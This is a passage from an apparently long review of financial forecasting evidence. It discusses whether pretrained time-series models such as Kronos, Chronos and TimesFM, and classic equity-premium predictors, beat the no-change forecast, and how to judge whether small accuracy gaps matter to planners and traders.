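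The ranking is no use to a trader, because the first move has already happened by the time it affects the second forecast. After Upadhyay randomized the direction of every one-minute move in the Nasdaq data, the mean-reversion rule still scored 0.331 at 30 minutes, about 95 percent of its original score. When Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together, which largely removes the effect, both Kronos and the rule had correlations slightly below zero.

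*Kronos* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model pretrained on over 12 billion records of prices and trading volume from 45 exchanges. The paper reports a rank correlation for price forecasts 93 percent higher than that of the leading foundation model and 87 percent higher than that of the best model without pretraining. It uses a different rank measure, which compares the forecast path with the actual path. In Upadhyay's simulations this measure averaged about zero on random walks, so it does not have the within-day fault.

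Correlation cannot be used to compare a model with the no-change forecast, because that forecast is a flat path and a flat path has no defined correlation with anything. A large percentage gain in correlation can also mean little if it starts from a very low base. A rise from 0.02 to 0.0386 is a gain of 93 percent, but a correlation of 0.0386 can reduce the squared error by at most 0.15 percent.

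In *FinTSBridge* (2025), forecasting the last observed value gave a competitive squared error but almost no correlation with market trends. The paper treats the low correlation as a weakness because it makes the forecast useless for trading. The no-change forecast can't guide trades, since it never favors a rise or a fall, but it can still serve as a benchmark for accuracy.

Directional accuracy can mislead in rising markets, because anyone who always predicts a rise will appear to have skill. In *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, Cheung (2026) adapted TimesFM to share prices, and the model at first seemed to predict the direction correctly about 80 percent of the time. A rule that always predicted a rise did about as well. In the earlier example of a share index with daily shocks of 1 percent and a drift of 0.03 percent, the same rule would be right about 68 percent of the time over 250-day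 periods.

Upadhyay's models had one apparent success, in forecasting the size of price moves, which can be predictable even if prices follow a martingale. At five minutes, Moirai's loss on a standard volatility measure was lower than that of HAR, a common regression on past volatility, by 3 percent for the Nasdaq and 2 percent for the S&P. But Upadhyay had already divided the returns given to Moirai by a weighted average of recent volatility, and Moirai's loss was about 1.5 percent higher than that of the average alone.

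Shi and colleagues report that Kronos forecasts volatility with a 9 percent lower mean absolute error, but this result does not show whether it can forecast the price.

Kronos ranked next-day Nasdaq returns better than chance over 349 sessions, with a correlation of 0.116 and a p-value of 0.015. Trading one small contract on its forecasts earned $4,682, while holding the contract throughout earned $13,587. Over the next 119 sessions, the correlation fell to −0.008. Kronos did better on the S&P in the later data, with a correlation of 0.228, but Upadhyay does not count this as a success because it was one of four further results examined after the main test had failed.

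### What the test could have missed

To test how strong a pattern had to be for the study to detect it, Upadhyay created artificial price histories. The sizes of the one-minute moves were real, but each move had a set probability of repeating the direction of the one before. The table shows how often four forecasters detected this pattern in 11 artificial Nasdaq histories of 2,000 forecasts each. The "oracle" was given the rule behind the pattern, while the ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small, estimated it from similar data. The R² column gives the share of the price change that the oracle could predict if all one-minute moves were the same size.

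| Chance of repeating, horizon | R² | Oracle | Ridge regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 5 minutes | 4.6% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, 5 minutes | 15% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 80%, 30 minutes | 2.0% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The foundation models did better than these counts suggest. With the strongest signal at five minutes, their errors were mostly 2 to 5 percent lower than those of the no-change forecast. This improvement was about a third to a half of the oracle's, but it was often not statistically significant. At 30 minutes, the errors of TiRex and Chronos-2 were 7 to 12 percent higher than those of the no-change forecast.

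The longer horizon is harder even for the oracle. When each one-minute move has an 80 percent chance of repeating the previous move's direction, the expected future movement totals only about 1.5 one-minute moves, however long the horizon, while the noise keeps growing. The comparison with the ridge regression is also uneven, because the foundation models were not trained on the planted pattern.

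When the chance of repeating was below about 60 percent, even the oracle rarely detected the pattern. At five minutes, 60 percent corresponds to an R² of about 0.9 percent. The study could therefore easily have missed a pattern as weak as Fama's daily correlation of 0.06 (an R² of 0.36 percent). This weakens its evidence about the market more than its evidence about the models, whose forecasts were clearly less accurate than the no-change forecast.

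Upadhyay also could not rule out that trading on the forecasts would be profitable. For a rule that traded in the direction of every forecast, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the average gain exceeded the trading cost in 60 percent of the Nasdaq combinations and 29 percent of the S&P combinations. The lower end was above zero in only 7 of the 160 combinations, roughly what chance would produce.

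The advance plan is weaker evidence than a public registration. Upadhyay kept the record on a local computer and did not save earlier versions of the plan, so outsiders cannot check those versions against their hashes. The programs that built the data had also printed the average and standard deviation of the test returns before the plan was fixed. A separate AI agent recalculated the main results from the saved forecasts and found no critical error.

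### Why good forecasts of returns are nearly flat

Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of Kronos's oversized forecasts. In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, the models' forecasts of hourly returns on 1,000 American shares were almost flat and ranked the shares poorly. The problem largely disappeared when the same models forecast trading volume for those shares.

A good forecast of returns can be nearly flat. If a forecast has a correlation of r with the outcome, its squared error is smallest when its standard deviation is r times that of the outcome. With an R² of 1 percent, r is 0.1, so the forecasts should vary only a tenth as much as the returns. If prices follow a martingale, r is zero and the forecasts should not vary at all, which gives Andreoletti's flat line.

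Poor ranking has a separate cause. The usual training methods score each series by itself, so they don't reward a model for predicting which shares will do better than others in the same hour. Wan and colleagues checked the published training objectives of 18 foundation models and found none that rewarded this.

Training models only to rank shares improved the ranking but made the forecasts more than 20 times as variable as the returns. A combined objective nearly tripled the correlation between forecasts and returns across shares and kept the forecasts about as variable as the returns. That is still far too variable for accuracy, because a forecast that varies as much as the returns but is only weakly correlated with them has an RMSE about 40 percent above that of the no-change forecast. Anyone who uses such a model to choose between shares may accept the larger error, but the better ranking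 is not evidence of a more accurate price forecast.

### Daily returns, bonds and currencies

The largest claimed gains over the no-change forecast come from Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*. They forecast the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta up to 20 trading days ahead, from ten starting points between August 2024 and February 2026. A foundation model had the lowest error in 8 of 10 comparisons among foundation models and neural networks trained separately on each share.

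The study found only two significant improvements over the random walk: Chronos for Amazon, with a relative MAE of 0.91, and Moirai 2.0 for Google, with 0.77. Both had a p-value of 0.042, before any correction for the number of tests.

Moirai's relative MAE of 0.77 for Google's daily returns is hard to believe. If the returns were Gaussian, it would mean that Moirai predicted about 40 percent of their variation, but Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin say the usual figure for daily share returns is below 1 percent. Their tables are also inconsistent. Dividing a model's error by its relative MAE should give the same no-change error for every model of the same share, but for Apple's log returns this gives 0.0101 for TimesFM and 0.0121 for Chronos. The models may have forecast different days, in which case even the rankings are unreliable.

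Konat and Sarwas (2026) tested four pretrained models on 19 bond and currency instruments. According to Upadhyay, none outperformed the random walk.

Such studies are hard to compare because researchers clean their data differently. The US Office of Financial Research explains in *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) that choices such as how to treat stale prices can change a study's conclusions. *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets* (Bejarano, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests about a dozen methods on the same cleaned data for shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and other markets. Returns were nearly unforecastable with every type of method.

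Machine-learning and hybrid methods forecast better than the no-change forecast for bank indicators and for basis spreads, which are gaps between closely related prices, such as those of a Treasury bond and its futures contract. This fits the theory that competition removes predictable patterns from traded prices. Bank indicators are not traded prices, and a predictable spread can last if exploiting it costs more than it earns.

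### Models trained on financial data

If foundation models fail because they were trained on the wrong kind of data, training them on returns should help. Rahimikia and colleagues tested this with daily share returns from 94 countries and regions. They forecast the next day's return on American shares from 2001 to 2023, a test sample of 18 million observations. Their benchmark forecast was the risk-free interest rate, which over one day is almost the same as no change.

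The table gives results for models that received the last 512 days of returns. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the strongest conventional competitor. The relative RMSEs are approximate because they come from averages of yearly R² values. The last column gives the annualized Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation, before trading costs. The portfolio each day bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest.

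| Model | Relative RMSE | Correct direction | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1.0002 | 51.2% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, as released | 1.007 | 51.0% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned on returns | 1.009 | 50.3% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, trained only on returns | 1.003 | 51.4% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, as released | 1.014 | 49.8% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned on returns | 1.57 | 50.0% | −0.73 |
| TimesFM, trained only on returns | 1.07 | 51.1% | 3.61 |

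Training on returns from the start improved Chronos on every measure. It also improved TimesFM's direction and portfolio results, but not its squared error. No model in the table beat the benchmark, although CatBoost nearly matched it. CatBoost did beat the benchmark among the smallest quarter of companies, one of the few clear gains over it in this research. Its R² there averaged 0.57 percent across four input lengths, equivalent to a relative RMSE of 0.997.

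Larger training sets helped further. A version of TimesFM trained on global returns and company characteristics reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's, although its R² was still about −1.3 percent. Adding artificial series instead of company characteristics gave similar gains, so the amount and variety of data may matter more than its financial content.

A portfolio can have a high Sharpe ratio even when the forecasts behind it have a negative R², because the portfolio depends only on which shares rank highest and lowest. Toto, another foundation model, is an extreme case, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 and an R² of −111 percent. But the portfolios gave every share equal weight, which favors small companies, and changed their holdings daily. When Rahimikia and colleagues weighted the shares by market value, the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.32 for CatBoost and 1.04 for the Chronos model trained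 on returns. With trading costs of 0.4 percent, every strategy for which they reported costs had a negative Sharpe ratio.

On FinText, the page where it releases its models, the team describes "large gains in both predictive accuracy and portfolio performance" from training on financial data. In the November 2026 revision of its paper, the team more cautiously concludes that foundation models do not consistently outperform strong benchmarks, which describes the table better.

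### When the test data may be in the training data

A model pretrained on public data may have learned from the same prices used to test it, so that its forecasts are partly memorized. This contamination would normally make the model look too accurate, so it can cast doubt on results that beat the no-change forecast but cannot easily explain why a model fails to beat it.

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin report that two models beat the no-change forecast. The original Chronos came out before their test period began, but Moirai 2.0, which had the larger gain, came out partway through it, so its result is more open to contamination.

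Rahimikia and colleagues trained new models for each test year using only data up to the end of the previous year, so the models could not have learned from the data they were tested on. This safeguard does not cover their results for publicly released models, which may have learned from some of the 2001–2023 data.

Upadhyay relied on dates instead. The main test data came after the cutoff for Kronos's training data and after the release of Chronos-Bolt, but some of the other models were released during 2025 and may have been trained on data from part of the test period. The data from September and October 2026 came after every release, though they cover only 39 trading days. Upadhyay also compared errors before and after the models' training cutoffs. For Chronos on 30-minute Nasdaq forecasts, the relative MAE was 1.086 before and 1.084 after, so there was no sign that it had memorized prices.

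### Bitcoin and the longer horizon

In *Bitcoin's Power Law*, Baquero and Menezes (2026) fitted several curves and standard statistical models to Bitcoin's price and forecast it up to two years ahead, starting on the first day of each year from 2014 to 2024. One curve was a power law, in which the price grows in proportion to a fixed power of Bitcoin's age. A more flexible curve was the sum of three S-shaped waves of growth. The table gives each model's average RMSE in the logarithm of the price, relative to that of the no-change forecast.

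| Horizon | Power law | Three waves | Random walk with drift | p-value, power law against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.002 |
| 3 months | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.011 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 0.74 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| 18 months | 0.63 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 24 months | 0.52 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.08 |

At one and three months, the no-change forecast was the most accurate. The three-wave curve fitted past prices much better than the power law but forecast worse than no change at every horizon. It could not produce a fourth wave, so it predicted that growth would level off. A polynomial with the same number of coefficients as the three-wave curve failed completely at long horizons.

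The power law's advantage over the no-change forecast at 12 to 24 months is large but not statistically significant. Baquero and Menezes emphasize that it beat "every standard baseline" at these horizons with p-values below 0.05, but all four baselines, a random walk with drift and three other statistical models, extrapolated recent growth and did worse than the no-change forecast. The 11 two-year forecasts also overlap, so they cover only about six separate periods.

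Bitcoin's enormous rise favored any curve that predicted further but slowing growth. Each forecast used only earlier prices, but the idea of fitting a power law became popular after much of that rise had happened. The estimated power ranges from 5.65 to 16.49, depending on the date used as the start of Bitcoin's age. A fair test would fix the curve and its starting date now and compare it with the no-change forecast on prices after March 2026, when the data end. That will take a long time, because it adds only one separate two-year period every two years.

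## When a small accuracy gap matters

Most of the believable gains over the no-change forecast at short horizons are below 1 percent of the RMSE. The value of such a gain varies by user. A gap in accuracy is material if using the model instead of the benchmark would improve the result of a particular decision by more than the model costs to use. Statistical significance doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the forecasts and the data.

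### One ratio, two users

Suppose a refinery planner is budgeting for oil, and the no-change forecast has a typical error of $8 a barrel. A model with a relative RMSE of 0.995, which is an R² of 1 percent, has a typical error of $7.96, or 4 cents less. If errors are Gaussian and the planner keeps a reserve large enough to cover the price 95 percent of the time, the model reduces the reserve from $13.16 a barrel to $13.09. On a million barrels, that frees about $66,000, which would earn $3,300 a year at 5 percent interest, probably less than the model would cost to run.

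A trader might instead use the model only for its sign, buying one barrel when it forecasts a rise and selling one when it forecasts a fall. Let σ be the standard deviation of the price change, and r the correlation between forecast and outcome, which is the square root of R², or 0.1. If both are normally distributed and average zero, a forecast that is z of its own standard deviations above zero implies an expected price change of r × σ × z. The trader takes the side the forecast favors, and so expects to earn r × σ × |z|. The average of |z| is √(2/π), or 0.80, which gives

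expected profit per trade = 0.80 × r × σ = 0.08σ.

With the planner's σ of $8, the trader would earn 64 cents a barrel before costs, sixteen times the planner's gain of 4 cents. The reduction in RMSE is roughly r²σ/2, while the trader's profit is proportional to r. If r fell by half, the planner would gain only 1 cent, but the trader would still earn 32 cents.

The trader gets the direction right only 53.2 percent of the time. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026) gives the formula for this share under the same assumptions, ½ + arcsin(r)/π. If the forecasts were right equally often for large and small moves, the trader would earn only 0.05σ per trade. The rest of the profit comes from being right more often when the move is large. Even before costs, a trader who made one such trade a month would lose money in about 39 percent of years.

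Trading costs can determine whether a small accuracy gap is profitable. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percent, a gain of 0.08σ is 0.40 percent a trade before costs. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, cite an estimate that buying and later selling large American shares cost institutions about 0.38 percent in 1991–93. They put the cost of trading a typical $250,000 futures contract at $10 to $30, or about 0.01 percent. After these costs, the same forecasts would have earned almost nothing in shares and nearly the full 0.40 percent in futures.

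### Campbell and Thompson's argument

An investor who buys more when the forecast is stronger can do better than one who follows only its sign. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, used such an investor to argue that even a very small R² can be valuable.

Their investor divides money between shares and a safe asset. The excess return on shares, which is their return minus the safe interest rate, equals μ + x + ε, where μ is the average, x is the part known in advance from a forecast, and ε is the surprise. The excess return has total variance V, and x accounts for a fraction R² of it. A mean-variance investor maximizes the expected portfolio return minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ measures aversion to risk. The best proportion to hold in shares is the expected excess return divided by the product of γ and the variance of the excess return.

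Without the forecast, the investor always holds μ/(γV) in shares and earns an average excess return of μ²/(γV). This equals S²/γ, where S is the Sharpe ratio, μ/√V. With the forecast, the investor holds (μ + x)/[γ(1 − R²)V], because x is no longer a source of risk. The average excess return becomes (S² + R²)/[γ(1 − R²)]. Subtracting the first result from the second and dividing by the first gives the proportional rise:

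R²/(1 − R²) × (1 + S²)/S².

For American shares since 1871, Campbell and Thompson found a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, so S² is about 0.012. An R² of 1 percent then raises the investor's expected excess return by about 85 percent. With a γ of 3, that return rises from 0.40 to 0.74 percent a month, or about 4.1 percentage points a year. In their data, forecasts from the ratio of ten-year average earnings to share prices had an out-of-sample R² of 0.43 percent, which implies a 36 percent rise in expected excess return.

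Some of the higher return compensates for more risk, as Campbell and Thompson acknowledge. In the example with an R² of 1 percent, the portfolio's standard deviation rises by 38 percent. If the investor scaled down the holdings to keep risk unchanged, the expected excess return would rise by about a third instead of 85 percent. The gain in the investor's objective, which subtracts a penalty for risk, is half the extra return, or 2.0 percent a year.

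The formula also helps identify implausibly good results. Campbell and Thompson advise comparing R² with S² and write that regressions with a large R² "would be too profitable to believe". A monthly R² of 10 percent would increase the expected excess return more than ninefold. Because S² grows with the horizon, a larger R² is credible for annual returns than for monthly ones.

### What the argument assumes

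The 85 percent figure assumes that the investor knows the true coefficients, trades for free, can borrow without limit and can rely on the relation to last. The table shows the yearly gain, after the penalty for risk, when some of these assumptions are relaxed one at a time. It assumes a γ of 3 and monthly returns with a standard deviation of 5 percent. Where trading is not free, each purchase or sale costs 0.19 percent, half the round-trip cost of 0.38 percent.

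| Case | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 2.0% |
| Forecasting coefficient estimated from 500 months | 1.6% |
| Estimated from 120 months | 0.4% |
| Estimated from 60 months | −1.3% |
| No borrowing or short selling | 1.4% |
| Trading costs, forecast unrelated from month to month | 0.3% |
| Trading costs, 98% of the forecast carries over each month | 1.8% |

Estimation error reduces forecast accuracy the most. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) derives planning formulas for the expected out-of-sample R² from the sample size, the number of predictors, the true R² and how evenly the data are spread. A lower R² leads directly to a worse result for an investor who sets the size of each position by the forecast. If m is the true expected return and f the forecast, this investor's objective depends on m² − (m − f)², so every increase in the squared error reduces the gain. RMSE is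 therefore the right criterion for this investor, at least while volatility is constant.

The two rows on trading costs use forecasts of the same accuracy. When the forecast changes completely each month, the investor trades about three quarters of the portfolio monthly. A forecast based on a valuation ratio changes slowly and requires much less trading. Campbell and Thompson did not model these costs, but they argued that gains of 0.5 percent a year, which were common in their tests, would cover substantial trading costs.

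Limits on borrowing matter more for investors who are less averse to risk, because they would want to hold several times their wealth in shares. In their historical tests, Campbell and Thompson allowed between 0 and 150 percent of the portfolio in shares. An investor already at the upper limit gains nothing from a forecast of an even higher return.

### Why the benchmark for shares includes drift

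Shares usually earn more than safe assets, so Campbell and Thompson compared their forecasts with the average past excess return, which is a random walk with drift applied to returns above the interest rate. If their benchmark had been a forecast of zero excess return, a forecaster who knew only the long-run average would have had an R² of S²/(1 + S²), or 1.2 percent for monthly returns. That is more than most share-market predictors achieve, though it requires no ability to tell good months from bad.

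The drift also reduces the value of trading on the forecast's sign, which is 0.08σ a month only for an asset without drift. With the same S² of 0.012 and an R² of 1 percent, the forecast is positive about 86 percent of the time, so the trader would usually hold shares, as a permanent shareholder does. Selling short in the other months adds only about 0.014σ a month, or 0.07 percent, to the return from holding shares throughout. Moving into the safe asset instead adds half as much.

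A complicated model can make nearly the same forecast as a simple one. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) re-examined a model with a very large number of variables, which researchers had used to argue for the "virtue of complexity". Its preferred version had an out-of-sample R² of almost exactly zero against the historical average, but a Sharpe ratio of 0.45 over the full sample. A model with only a constant had nearly the same Sharpe ratio. The complex model's coefficients were heavily constrained, which pushed its forecasts toward the average return, and holding shares had been profitable.

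The historical average is itself a noisy estimate. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) therefore uses zero as its main benchmark, but it also reports results against the historical average, which are generally lower. Against that average, its method for adapting to changing markets had a monthly R² of 4.1 percent across 17 industry portfolios. With an S² of 0.012, Campbell and Thompson's formula implies a 360 percent rise in expected excess return, which is large enough to justify checking for errors before trading on the result. The R² also ranged from −1.9 percent in the 1990 recession to 11.5 percent in the 2001 recession.

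### Predictors that stopped working

Welch and Goyal tested whether the best-known predictors of the American share market had beaten the historical average. They examined dividend and earnings ratios, interest rates, inflation, share issues and several other variables, using data up to 2005. Most had predicted poorly for 30 years, and much of their earlier success came from the oil shock of 1973–75.

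Campbell and Thompson replied that unrestricted regressions can give absurd forecasts, such as a negative return on shares after prices have collapsed. They ruled out negative forecasts of the excess return and coefficients with the wrong sign. For valuation ratios, they also took the coefficients from a simple theory in which the expected return is the dividend yield plus the growth that reinvested profits can support. Their monthly out-of-sample R² then ranged from 0.24 to 0.97 percent, compared with −0.66 to 0.32 percent for the unrestricted regressions. The theory can help even if it is not exactly true, because the investor has fewer coefficients to estimate.

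Welch and Goyal accepted that an investor could reasonably rule out negative forecasts, but they found that doing so did not make the predictors reliable. The table shows five predictors that did relatively well with that restriction. The gain is what an investor with a γ of 3 would have paid each year for the forecasts, before trading costs. R² is adjusted for the number of coefficients.

| Predictor | R², whole test | R², last 30 years | Yearly gain, whole test | Months at the 150% limit |
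|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares as a proportion of new securities issued | 0.30% | −1.00% | 1.6% | 56% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.25% | −1.06% | 1.1% | 16% |
| Long-term minus short-term interest rate | 0.21% | −0.81% | 1.7% | 59% |
| Dividend–price ratio | 0.17% | −1.09% | −1.2% | 16% |
| Relative prices of high-risk and low-risk shares | 0.15% | −0.41% | 0.7% | 14% |

All five had a negative R² over the last 30 years. The dividend–price ratio had a positive R² over the whole test but would have lost the investor money, which can happen when volatility changes and holdings are limited. Welch and Goyal also found gains from some forecasts that were less accurate than the average, because a γ of 3 favored holding more shares in a period when shares did well. At a γ of 7.48, which would make an investor indifferent between shares and Treasury bills, the share-issue variable's yearly gain fell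 from 1.6 to 1.0 percent.

One predictor, based on consumption, wealth and income, gained 0.7 percent a year if investors had the data immediately. The government publishes the figures one to two months later, and a one-month delay turned the gain into a loss of 1.4 percent.

A predictor can be useful despite a long run of poor forecasts. In an earlier version of their paper, Campbell and Thompson showed that a genuine and stable predictor is quite likely to do badly out of sample for a long time. Even with known coefficients, a model with a true R² of 1 percent would lose to the benchmark over 30 years of monthly forecasts about one time in six. But Welch and Goyal found no model that had done better than the benchmark over the last 30 years. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for all of these failures than for one, although they are not independent, because the models all forecast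 the same returns.

Later evidence has mostly supported Welch and Goyal's doubts. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) added 29 variables from 26 newer papers and extended the data to 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in the full sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A small number still did reasonably well. In results on Welch's website, which use data to 2020, the ratio of business investment to capital had an out-of-sample R² of 2.3 percent for quarterly returns, and its coefficient had the same sign in both halves of the sample. A 2016 predictor based on short selling had an R² of 0.74 percent, but its coefficient changed sign between the halves.

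Newer methods have not settled the dispute. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) tested nine strategies for moving in and out of the S&P 500. All nine had a Sharpe ratio significantly above zero by the usual test, and six still did after a correction for forecast uncertainty. None did significantly better than any of the three passive benchmarks.

*Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, a Sharpe ratio of 1.08 in historical data from combining a simple return forecast with a strict limit on estimated risk. Holding each asset at its average proportion throughout produced 0.73, so the difference came from changing the proportions over time. This comparison is better than one with a Sharpe ratio of zero, but it does not show that an investor at the start of the period would have chosen these assets and rules.

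### How much survives publication

Researchers have much more data on differences between shares than on the market as a whole. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 variables that 80 studies had used to predict which shares would do better than others. For each variable, they calculated the return from buying the shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short those with the lowest, usually with a fifth of shares in each group. They compared these returns over the period the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

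The average monthly return was 0.58 percent in the original period, 0.40 percent between that period and publication, and 0.26 percent after publication. When McLean and Pontiff compared each variable with its own performance in the original period, they found declines of 26 percent before publication and 58 percent after. Researchers' searching of the data accounts for at most 26 percent of the original return, since some of the earlier decline may have come from traders who learned of a pattern before publication. Publication itself therefore accounts for at least 32 percentage points of the later decline.

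If competition caused that decline, it should have been largest where trading is cheap. Returns did fall more for portfolios of shares that were easy to trade and had little company-specific risk. Trading volume in the affected shares also rose after publication. But McLean and Pontiff could reject both the view that the patterns vanished entirely and the view that publication changed nothing.

A more recent study, listed among CFM's *Academic Papers*, measured how much the Sharpe ratios of published strategies fell out of sample. The year of publication explained 30 percent of the differences in this decline between strategies, and the decline was 5 percentage points larger for each later year. Either faster competition or more searching by researchers could produce this trend.

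These results do not apply directly to forecasts of an index, a currency or a commodity, but they suggest how much a small accuracy gap can shrink. If a weaker correlation cut the sign-following trader's profit by 58 percent, the profit would fall from 0.08σ to 0.034σ a trade. R² would fall by 82 percent, because it depends on the square of the correlation, and the relative RMSE would rise from 0.995 to 0.999.

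### Direction and profit as criteria

*A reappraisal of the Meese–Rogoff puzzle* (Moosa and Burns, 2014) argues that exchange-rate models seem to fail because economists judge them by RMSE. Moosa and Burns used the same exchange rates, dates and estimation methods as the 1983 test. The random walk still had the lower RMSE, even when they let the models' coefficients change over time. But the same models beat the random walk on direction, on a measure that combines direction with size, and on profit.

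A model can be useful even when its RMSE is worse than that of the no-change forecast. Suppose the forecasts with a correlation of 0.1 are three times as large as they should be. Their relative RMSE is 1.015, but a trader who uses only their sign still earns 0.08σ on average. An investor who sized positions by those forecasts would take far too much risk and would do better to ignore them.

Directional accuracy gives every move the same weight, regardless of size. A forecaster who gains $1 on each of nine trades and loses $10 on the tenth is right 90 percent of the time but loses $1 overall. Small samples also make it hard to distinguish skill from chance. The 1983 test had about 55 monthly forecasts, so even if the forecasts were independent, a model would have had to be right about 63 percent of the time to differ significantly from a coin toss.

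The no-change forecast is also too easy to beat on these criteria, because it never predicts a direction. A better benchmark for a currency model's profits is the profit from borrowing in the low-interest currency and lending in the other, which is the trade that a no-change forecast implies. For shares, the benchmark is holding them throughout, which earned 12.65 percent a year from 1981 to 2021, the test period of *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026). For VIX futures, the benchmark is a constant bet that their price will fall.

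Monthly averages can make directional accuracy look especially impressive. In the random-walk simulations of *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, by McCarthy and Snudden, forecasts based only on the latest price predicted the direction of the monthly average correctly 74 percent of the time. A trader cannot profit from this accuracy, because he has to buy at the latest price rather than at last month's average.

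McCarthy and Snudden found the same problem in real data. Models that used daily or end-of-month prices predicted the direction of ordinary exchange rates significantly better than last month's average in 93 to 95 percent of countries, but significantly better than the latest price in only 5 to 18 percent. For inflation-adjusted rates against a basket of currencies, the same change of benchmark lowered the share from nearly all countries to between 26 and 30 percent. Some predictability in these rates therefore seems to be real, although nobody can trade such an index directly.

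The 1983 test used single-day rates for the mark, the yen and the pound, so this does not refute Moosa and Burns. But it does mean that researchers who switch from RMSE to direction need to take as much care over the benchmark as before. They should choose the criterion based on how someone will use the forecast, before seeing which one favors the model.

### A procedure for judging a gap

The researcher should first name the decision the forecast will inform. "Forecasting oil" is too vague, because a refinery's annual budget and a monthly futures trade depend on different prices, horizons and measures of loss. The decision also determines which benchmark to use, such as the latest price, the futures price or the historical average return.

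The next step is to set the smallest meaningful improvement, before testing. The 2026 study of index futures set it at 0.5 percent for every model, but a user can derive it from the decision. If a sign-following trader pays c per trade, the model must have a relative RMSE below

√[1 − (c / 0.8σ)²]

to cover the cost. The table applies this to monthly trades with a σ of 5 percent, and compares them with a planner who would change a budget only for an improvement of at least 50 cents a barrel.

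| User | Requirement | Relative RMSE needed |
|---|---|---|
| Oil planner with a typical error of $8 | 50 cents | 0.938 |
| Share trader | Cost of 0.38% a trade | 0.995 |
| Futures trader | Cost of 0.01% a trade | 0.999997 |

These thresholds for traders cover only costs, so anyone who also wants compensation for risk needs a larger gap. They assume no drift and forecasts of the right size. A trader should therefore also calculate profits directly, using prices at which they could have traded and subtracting the cost of data, staff and computing.

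The researcher should then report a confidence interval for the gap and translate both ends into the user's terms. With 240 independent monthly forecasts, an estimated relative RMSE of 0.995 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.982 to 1.008. For the planner, that interval runs from a gain of 14 cents to a loss of 6 cents, which is enough to reject the model. For the futures trader, the same interval is consistent with both a very profitable model and a useless one.

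The last check is whether the gap persists across periods and, for futures, across neighboring maturities, since one good year can produce a respectable average. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) treats the difference between two models' losses as an investment return and calculates its Sharpe ratio and worst run of losses. The resulting ranking often differs from the ranking by RMSE. In American economic data, a survey of professional forecasters was not the most accurate forecast, but it was hard to beat because it rarely made large errors. A planner who could not survive one very large error might reasonably prefer such a forecast to one with a slightly lower RMSE.

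A gap can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. With 5,000 independent forecasts, the interval around 0.995 would narrow to about 0.992 to 0.998. The planner would then know that the model was better, but by only 2 to 6 cents a barrel.

A gap can also be valuable but undetectable. A futures trader who truly earned 0.08σ a month would need about 50 years of trades for the expected test statistic to reach 1.96. Waiting that long would mean giving up most of a career's profits. To trade sooner, the trader has to rely on something other than the record, such as a known reason why the pattern exists and why competitors have not removed it. Without such a reason, a few good years are much more likely to reflect luck or a search over many models.
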